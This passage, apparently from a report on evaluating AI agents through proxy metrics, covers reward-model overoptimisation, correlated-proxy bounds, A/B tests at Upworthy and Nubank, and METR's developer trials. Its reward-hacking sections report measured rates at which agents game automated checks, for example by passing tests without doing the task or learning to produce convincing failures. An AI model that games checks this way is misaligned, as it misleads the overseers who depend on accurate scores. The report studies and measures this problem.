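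The ranking of more recent models also depends on the benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from 91 projects, 16 points ahead of the next model. On FrontierCode's hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, less than half of Claude Opus 4.8's score. The benchmarks' different graders may not fully explain this difference, because the tasks also differ and DeepSWE may not have included Opus 4.8.

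## What happens when agents are trained or selected on the proxy

Evaluators usually measure a proxy's accuracy on runs that were not selected by score. Developers then use the same proxy to pick one of several attempts or to train the next version of the agent. Both uses favour high-scoring runs, and a run can score high because it succeeded or because the proxy overrates it. The resulting runs therefore contain more of the proxy's mistakes than an ordinary sample, and a proxy that used to agree with true success may no longer do so.

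### Retrying until a check passes

Suppose an agent retries a task until an automated check passes. Each try has a 20% chance of truly succeeding, and the check passes every success but also 10% of failures. Out of 100 tries, the check passes 20 successes and 8 failures, so 20 of the 28 accepted answers, or 71%, are right. Allowing more retries doesn't change this figure, because every try has the same odds.

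| Tries allowed | Tasks with an accepted answer | Tasks truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 63% | 45% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 71% |

Retrying helps here, but with retries the check overstates success by 29 points, up from 8. On harder tasks, where only 2% of tries succeed, 100 tries produce an average of 2 successes and 9.8 false passes, so only 17% of accepted answers are right.

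In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on short programming problems. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem on one benchmark and 50 on another. Programs that passed the benchmark's original tests were accepted, and a much larger set of tests determined true success. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the larger set. If a weak model's accepted programs are right less often than a single attempt by a strong model, the weak model can't match the strong one however often it retries. Many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

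Most real task sets mix easy and hard tasks, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls as the number of retries rises. Suppose the agent's success rate is 20% on half the tasks and 2% on the other half. Among answers accepted on the first try, 55% are right. With unlimited retries, the agent eventually gets an answer accepted for every hard task, and the share falls to 44%. Stroebl and colleagues observed a similar decline, steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models.

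The best number of tries therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, an agent facing this mix should stop after three tries, and by the seventh the expected benefit has disappeared. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computing.

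These calculations assume that each try is independent of the last. An agent that sees the check's result can adapt to it, which may produce false passes faster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit that searched for incorrect changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The audit found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts.

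### Over-optimising a reward model

Many training methods use a graded score instead of a pass/fail check. The score often comes from a reward model, a language model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which one they will prefer. Even if the model's errors are random, picking the answer with the highest score partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. When true quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, an answer's expected quality advantage over the average is its score advantage multiplied by the score's reliability, the share of the score's variance that comes from real differences in quality. If the reliability is one half, an answer that scores four points above average is expected to be two points better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

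Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against each small model and checked the results with the large one.

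They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With true reward R set to zero at the start, the fitted curves were

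best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and then declines, while the small model's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions with n up to 60,000.

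Larger reward models and more training data both raised true reward. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data. Penalising distance from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve true reward at any given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

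These experiments used GPT-3 models and single replies, and the "true" reward was itself a model's score, so their constants are unlikely to apply to a modern agent. The proxy score doesn't show where the true reward peaks, so a team can find the peak only by measuring true outcomes during training.

### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that explains why a reasonable proxy can fail. The definition starts from a base policy, which is the system's behaviour before optimisation. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues was so strict that only a rescaled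 copy of the true reward was safe from hacking.

One of their examples is a simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. When trained to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block ramps, so the correlation under the base policy could not show what would happen if they did. Similarly, in medicine's surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a measure that correlates with better patient outcomes but makes those outcomes worse.

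Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² divergence is zero if the new policy behaves like the base policy, and grows quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8, or 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

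Suppose one kind of behaviour grows from 1% to 50% of what the system does, while the other behaviours keep their relative proportions. Then χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain would have to be about three standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in true success. If the new policy does something the base policy never did, the bound doesn't apply.

The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only when the right-hand side is positive, and it does not show that training can make it positive. To compute the bound, a team also needs r, which it can estimate only from runs with known true outcomes.

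The bound suggests penalising χ² during training. The next table gives the true reward in five test settings, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with a χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
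| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Plant-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone lowered true reward in every setting, while training with the penalty improved it. But Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a team could not identify without measuring true outcomes.

What the penalty measures also matters for systems that act over many steps. Chatbot training usually penalises changes in the probability of each action. In the insulin setting, slightly smaller doses hardly changed those probabilities but gradually pushed patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the system reaches prevented this. An agent that takes dozens of steps could drift in the same way.

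### Reward-model accuracy and the quality of the trained model

Before using a reward model, developers usually measure its accuracy, which is how often it scores the better answer higher in comparisons held out from its training. If accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting language model, developers could compare reward models without the expense of training a language model with each one.

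Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of wrong labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. A proxy's accuracy predicted results better for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality.

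In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used people's votes as the true outcome. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with preferences from each of nine reward models, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the resulting models. Of the single kinds of measure, a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons correlated best with the outcome, at about 0.77. Its accuracy in ranking whole systems had almost no correlation with the outcome, and its score on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, had a negative correlation. Four of the nine trained models scored no higher with users than the model they started from.

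The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures also inflates it. A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average score did, perhaps because training exploits any weak area.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, used a larger sample of 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor ones but did not distinguish among the rest. Those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all gave similarly good results if they came from the same model family as the language model being trained and had learned from similar prompts. Without that match, even top-scoring reward models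 often failed to improve the language model.

Later results for reinforcement learning are weaker. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
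|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | Training on preferred and rejected answers | about 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The pattern makes sense because best-of-n chooses among answers the original model would produce anyway, so the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is informative. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards new answers, where that accuracy may differ.

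Another reason, according to Shang and colleagues, is that accuracy counts every error as equally bad. Errors on answers that the model almost never gives have little effect on training, and some errors even help. If a model often gives mediocre answers and rarely excellent ones, scoring the mediocre answers correctly can make it settle on them, while scoring them too low pushes it towards the excellent ones. Partial credit, as in *ProCredit*, can therefore make training worse. When Shang and colleagues gave a model half a point for each of two instructions it followed, it sometimes learned only the easier one, whereas it learned both when rewarded only for following both. When the two instructions were about equally hard, either reward worked.

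Adjusting accuracy for harmless errors usually improved the correlation but left it below 0.4. *R-Align* reports a much higher correlation, 0.947 on one benchmark, for a score that also checks whether the reward model's reasoning is sound. Other groups would need to reproduce this result before developers could rely on it.

### Errors that training can exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude that for automated checks, too, the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. They multiply the training signal by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the same factor by which an imperfect judge shrinks the measured difference between two versions. In one study, reversing the reward on 40% of questions reduced this factor to 0.2, but the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, a different model collapsed when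 only 30% of rewards were wrong.

False passes are far more damaging when the model can learn to produce them at will. In a controlled experiment, one exploitable flaw in the check reduced final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the flaw gave and how often the model triggered it at the start. In another study, incomplete tests raised the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, because the model did not learn to exploit them. Two checks with the same specificity before training can therefore lead to very different results.

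Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a model from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checks for agents that do long tasks with tools. The evidence on such agents is mainly about how often they exploit a check.

### How often agents pass without doing the task

Measured rates of reward hacking range from 0% to 84%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* (2026) found much higher rates on long coding tasks. On Kernel-Bench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics processors, three models exploited the score in 70% to 84% of runs. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems, the average was 44%.

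Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest exploit rate on Kernel-Bench, 84.0%, despite its 0% on the other benchmark. A team therefore can't assume that a model's rate on one set of tasks, with one check, will hold elsewhere. The rate also doesn't show how inaccurate the score is. GPT-5.1-Codex exploited Kernel-Bench least often, but its scores overstated real performance the most. In *SpecBench*, the gap between measured and real performance widened as agents took more steps.

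*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its AI judges classed the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% across task types. Planted shortcuts probably make exploitation more common than in ordinary work, and the verdicts are themselves a proxy. Asking agents to ensure their results were valid reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Better checks seem to help more. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which closing loopholes in the graders cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing real success.

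Difficulty may be one cause. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. An agent has more to gain from exploiting a flawed check on tasks it rarely solves honestly, and a passing result on those tasks is also the least likely to be genuine.

### Validating the proxy again after training

Correcting the pass rate with labels from before training can make the problem worse. Suppose the proxy from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and the agent truly succeeds 40% of the time. Training leaves that success rate unchanged but teaches the agent to produce more convincing failures, so specificity falls to 0.50. The pass rate rises from 48% to 66%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates then gives (0.66 − 0.20)/0.70, or 66%, an apparent improvement of 26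 points even though the true success rate is still 40%.

Re-validating the proxy therefore requires true outcomes for new runs by the trained agent. Answers from the untrained version aren't enough, because training may have changed the behaviour that the proxy misjudges. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a check's false-pass and false-fail rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise warns that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. If the finished product will retry or choose the best of ten attempts, experts should label the attempts it selects.

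The training reward can't replace these labels. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing training problems and found a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and accuracy on new problems. The models with the lowest rewards had practised on problems they mostly failed, and some of them later did best on the new problems.

A team can also keep a stricter check out of training and use it only for auditing, as *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does. If the training score rises while the strict score stalls or falls, the team should stop and inspect the runs. Once the team uses the strict check to decide which version to keep, that check becomes a target too, so the final estimate needs fresh tasks and labels. Even a check that is better than the training score can be exploited. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could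 exploit their chatbot's "true" reward, so they did not train the chatbot on it.

Detecting rare flaws in a proxy requires a large sample. If experts examine 300 passing runs and find no false passes, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit), and further training could make such a flaw common. A team that continues training therefore needs to repeat the validation.

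Each validated version also adds an intervention with measured effects on both the proxy and the outcome, which trial-level surrogacy requires. The team should analyse versions trained on the proxy separately from ordinary prompt edits, because training can raise the score in ways that an edit made for other reasons would not.

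## Evidence from deployed products and randomised trials

Before releasing a change, many companies run an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the old or new version and compares the results. Companies that also score both versions offline obtain the two effects that trial-level surrogacy requires, one on the offline score and one on live users' outcomes.

### Headlines at Upworthy

The American website Upworthy used A/B tests to choose between headlines for the same article, and a public archive holds records of 32,487 of these tests. Schultzberg analysed part of the archive to show how a team might study its own past tests. In each test, he treated the headline that readers saw most often as the old version and the runner-up as the new one. After he removed tests with too few views and 1,050 from a period when the randomisation had failed, 183 changes remained.

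GPT-4o mini, the AI judge, rated every headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to make them click. The true outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, with a reliability of 0.93 for the effects on the judge's score and 0.74 for the effects on clicks, so noise should reduce the measured R² by no more than about a third. Even after correction for noise, the trial-level R² was only 0.023. With 183 changes, a rough 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.10, so a strong relationship is unlikely. With a risk limit of 10%, Schultzberg's rule would release a new headline only if it scored at least 134 points above the old one, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change went to an A/B test.

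The judge rated informativeness while Upworthy counted clicks, and a headline that gives away the point may leave readers with less reason to click. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a judge would do if it rated what makes people click. It does show that precise measurement can't make up for choosing a proxy that measures the wrong thing. Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten types by which feature of the headline changed, but each type had only 9 to 27 changes, too few to establish or rule out a relationship within any type. Headlines are also much simpler than agent tasks, since a reader reacts once to a single line of text.

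Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a study that used the same archive and the same model, GPT-4o mini, but asked a better-matched question. The model predicted how often a typical reader would click on each headline, and the researchers used these predictions in place of readers' clicks. The predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers, so a change that raised the click rate by one percentage point would appear to raise it by about 0.4 points.

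The researchers then used past tests to learn how predictions translate into clicks. On tests kept out of the fitting, a straight-line correction missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors. Two methods that combine many decision trees, which can fit curves, came within sampling error of the human result. But a correct overall effect doesn't show that the model can tell good headline changes from bad ones, because errors on individual changes can cancel out.

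Replacing people with predictions requires two of the assumptions behind the surrogate index, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy here means that the prediction captures everything about the change that affects people's behaviour. Comparability means that the prediction relates to behaviour as it did in past tests. Past tests can contradict these assumptions but can't confirm them for a new kind of change. Spotify points out that the method is therefore least trustworthy where it would save the most, for example with an untried pricing model. Headlines are close to an ideal case, because the changes resemble one another and language models were trained on a lot of text about what makes a headline engaging. Even with headlines, a correction to the predictions may stop working when the provider updates the model.

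### A customer-support agent at Nubank

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, has published a comparison for an AI agent that answers customers who ask where their new bank card is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) follows 11 versions of the agent. The first version is the baseline, which leaves ten changes to compare.

The offline score came from AI judges that checked for specific failures, such as not consulting the delivery data or not collecting a complete address. Three of the bank's analysts labelled between 90 and 888 examples for each check, and an automatic method rewrote the judges' instructions so that their verdicts matched the labels better. On held-out examples, the verdicts matched the analysts' labels 73% to 89% of the time on the four checks with published results. The 89% comes from only about 27 examples,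 and a judge that always gave the more common answer would have matched 78% of those labels.

The business outcomes were a satisfaction score and the self-service rate, which is the share of problems resolved without a human. The satisfaction score came from asking customers after the conversation how likely they were to recommend the service. The two versions with the largest offline gains cut the judged failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points. The satisfaction score barely changed for version 6, which had barely improved offline.

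Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Any coefficient based on ten changes would be uncertain, and a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. Nubank also used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions before launch, so nobody knows whether customers would have disliked those versions too.

The versions also differed in ways that could make the relationship look stronger than it is for a typical change. The baseline could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a human. Later versions could track deliveries, and the ability to send a replacement card was eventually added. Such additions are likely to improve any sensible offline score and please customers, but that is not evidence that the score can predict the effect of a small prompt edit.

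Schultzberg shows that combining different kinds of change can make a score look much more predictive than it is. Suppose half of a team's changes are small edits and half add new tools. Within each kind, effects on score and outcome are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the edits average zero on both measures and the new tools average 6, the combined data have an R² of 0.81, even though the score doesn't predict the outcome within either kind. The team therefore couldn't use the score to judge a small edit.

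One of Nubank's comparisons comes closer to isolating a single change. The team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and added an instruction to consult the tools before answering. Judged failures then fell on every check except conciseness, and the business outcomes improved. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one intervention.

Gupta and colleagues also report results for agents in other parts of the bank. For three of the five agents, they give figures for both the judges' scores and the outcomes.

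| Agent | Judged failures (points) | Satisfaction score (points) | Self-service rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | −20 to −25 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −3.5 | +40 | +2.9 |
| Credit limits | −11.3 and −15.0 on two checks | +4.5 | +7.5 |

Satisfaction with the debt agent rose about 11 points for each point that failures fell, while satisfaction with the credit-limit agent rose less than half a point. The judges checked for different failures in each product, so a point may not mean the same thing across products. A team therefore can't use the relationship it found in one product to set a release threshold for another. Offline scores can also miss faults that occur only in live use. Self-service fell 1.5 points for a fourth agent, which explains the bank's products, because some requests to the language model temporarily failed.

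The satisfaction score is an imperfect measure of success, since Bodhwani and colleagues found that satisfying conversations were no more likely to solve the customer's problem. A company can also raise the score by passing difficult customers to human staff. That can't explain the gain in card delivery, where the share of customers who needed a human fell sharply. But neither the score nor that share shows whether customers had to come back a week later with the same problem.

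### Choosing a proxy from 307 experiments

Mature products can have a far longer record of experiments. The recommendation system that Tripuraneni and colleagues studied had 307 past A/B tests, each with roughly one million to 100 million users. The proxies measured short-term user behaviour and did not use an AI judge. Product experts had picked three proxies that they believed reflected users' long-term satisfaction.

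The researchers scored each proxy on the tests in which both it and the long-term outcome changed significantly. A test added a point if the two moved in the same direction and subtracted one if they moved in opposite directions. The agreement score below is this total, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The last column estimates how closely the measured effect on the proxy tracks the true long-term effect.

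| Proxy | Tests with a significant change in the proxy | Agreement score | Correlation with the true long-term effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Third | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Weighted combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The first proxy usually agreed with the long-term outcome but seldom changed enough to be useful. The second changed six times as often but predicted the direction of the long-term effect much less reliably. The third was almost worthless, although it had seemed reasonable to people who knew the product well. The company could tell that it was worse than the other two only from its record of past tests.

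The combination gives more weight to proxies with little noise in small tests, and to noisier proxies that track the long-term outcome more closely in larger ones. All of this assumes that the next experiment resembles the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues found no significant evidence against this assumption in their data, but they warn that it may fail where conditions change quickly. An AI product whose underlying model changes every few months could easily be such a case, and its developers would rarely have 307 comparable tests to learn from.

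### METR's trials with software developers

Randomised trials can also reveal errors in proxies that people take for granted, such as users' own sense of whether a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's test of this proxy in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer requested.

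| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers misjudged the direction of the effect even though they had done the work themselves. They had also reported the hours used to measure it, task by task, but a single task doesn't show how long it would have taken under the other condition. Randomisation provides that comparison. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

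Earlier studies of working programmers had found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, code submissions or pull requests. Becker and colleagues explain that AI can increase all of these without more work getting done, because it may write longer code for the same function or lead developers to split one change into several. Their trial avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomisation. It doesn't prove the earlier studies wrong, since its developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects had very high standards. It also provides no evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

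In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its results unreliable, for reasons they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

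By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Time had also become harder to measure because developers worked on other things while an agent was running.

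METR's *February 2026 progress report* says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up considerably. This is plausible because the missing tasks probably make the estimated benefit too small. But both intervals include zero effect, and the trial can't show how large the true speed-up is.

One remedy is to give everyone the same task and let everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, or 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes a major reason to refuse to take part. But the design only compares two models on one task,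 so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Time saved on a task is only a proxy for what an employer gets. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose after adoption, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, but it covers code review, which a study of individual coding tasks can miss.

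### Lost outcome data and random audits

A team with a good record of past A/B tests may decide to trust its offline score and release changes that raise the score by a large amount without testing them. The team then stops learning whether large gains in the score still help users. In Schultzberg's running example, the rule sends the 80% of changes with small or moderate effects on the score to an A/B test, and the team would measure the outcome only for those.

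The team can still watch the overall resolution rate after a release, but with every customer on the new version, there is no comparison group. A rise could come from the new prompt or from a week of easier questions. The remaining A/B tests cover only small and moderate changes, so they might look the same as before even if the largest gains in the score had stopped bringing more solved problems.

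Statistical modelling can only partly fill the gap. If effects follow the normal distribution that Schultzberg assumes, the team can estimate the relationship from the changes it still tests and extrapolate to larger gains, but it has no data to check whether the relationship holds there.

Schultzberg's solution is to run an A/B test anyway on a random share of the changes that the rule would release. The share has to be random because, if engineers picked the releases they had doubts about, the results would not represent releases in general. The drawback is that some customers wait longer for what is usually an improvement.

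The running example shows roughly how many audits a team needs. Out of 200 changes, the rule releases about 27, which should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 percentage points on average. If the score stopped predicting anything, that average would fall to 0.05. A single A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points and can't reliably detect the difference. With ten audits and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would notice the drop about 84% of the time. If the average benefit fell only by half, the team would need roughly 25 audits, nearly every release, for an 80% chance of noticing. Random audits can therefore catch a complete breakdown with relatively few audits, but a gradual decline could go unnoticed for a long time.

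The team can audit rejected changes the same way. This exposes some customers to versions that are probably worse, but it is the only way to find out how many good changes the team is rejecting because of the score.

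## Open-ended tasks with no fixed population

A team can use random audits to stay informed about the changes it makes and the requests its customers send now, but the audits can't cover kinds of work that nobody has yet given the agent. That may not matter for a product with one narrow job. But users of a general-purpose agent can ask for almost anything, so it is hard to say which tasks its evaluation should represent.

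### Entry rules for patients and for tasks

A clinical trial has written entry rules. CAST, the heart-drug trial, set limits on the time since a patient's heart attack and on the number of extra heartbeats. Participants also had to agree to take part, so they were not a random sample of everyone who met the rules, but a doctor can still check whether a new patient would have qualified. When doctors later applied the result to other heart conditions, anyone who knew the rules could see that they had gone beyond the trial.

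A benchmark's rules usually describe how its designers found the tasks. SWE-bench, for example, uses issues that someone has already fixed, from projects whose tests can grade another fix. These requirements make the benchmark possible to run, but they don't define a kind of work that anyone wants done. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade.

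This affects which tasks a benchmark includes. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the software that turns videos of fruit flies into statistical results. The stages of this analysis took 447 lines of code on average, compared with 41 for the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, an existing benchmark of scientific programming, and the datasets were over 250 times as large. Scientists would like to hand over such stages because building one can take days or months. Small tasks are easier to collect and grade, but handing them over saves scientists less time.

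### What a confidence interval over tasks covers

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) takes a statistical approach to language-model evaluations, in which a score comes with a margin of error. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent passes 51% of 500 tasks, its pass rate has a margin of error of ±4.4 points. The formula for this margin assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from the task population, the set of tasks the result is meant to generalize to.

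If a team cares only about those 500 tasks, the tasks are the whole population, and the only uncertainty comes from variation in the agent's behaviour. Repeated runs can reduce that uncertainty almost to zero. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, there is also uncertainty about the tasks that weren't sampled, which repeated runs can't remove.

Related tasks also carry less information than independent ones. An agent that copes well with one project's code will tend to do well on the other issues from that project. If each group has m tasks and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks are worth only

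n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 projects. With equal shares, that would be about 42 tasks per project, and even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the 500 tasks to the equivalent of 165. The margin would grow from ±4.4 to ±7.6 points.

This adjustment corrects for dependence but not for the way the designers chose the projects. An interval computed from Python issues does not estimate how often the same agent will reconcile a company's accounts correctly. Adding more Python issues would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to accounting.

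### A change in the mix of tasks

A change in the mix of familiar tasks can also make a proxy metric misleading. For example, if a support agent handles refunds and gives advice, an AI judge can check the refunds in the database but has to assess the advice from the text alone, so it passes a much larger share of failed advice than of failed refunds.

| | Refunds | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
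| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Measured pass rate | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Share of passes that are real successes | 95% | 69% |

In spring, 80% of requests concern refunds, and the overall pass rate is 0.8 × 47.5 + 0.2 × 65.0, or 51%. By autumn, the proportions have reversed, and the pass rate is 61.5%. The agent solves exactly half of its customers' problems in both seasons. With 500 runs in each season, the two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the team would conclude that the agent had improved.

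Correcting the autumn score with labels from spring increases the error. In the spring mix, the judge's overall specificity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.88. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives (0.615 − 0.12)/0.78, which is 63.5%. The correction fails because advice makes up more of the failures in autumn, which lowers the judge's overall specificity.

Testing the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks removes the false improvement, but the result still depends on the mix. If a new version raises true success on both kinds of request by five points, the judge will show a gain of 3.9 points in the spring mix and 2.9 in the autumn mix. Even with a perfect judge, a prompt that raises success on refunds by five points and lowers it on advice by five will raise overall success by three points in the spring mix and lower it by three in the autumn mix.

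### Exchangeability and pooling

To apply past results to new cases, a team has to assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that they come from one class and their results give no clue as to which came first. The support agent's requests are not exchangeable because autumn runs are more likely to pass the judge than spring runs.

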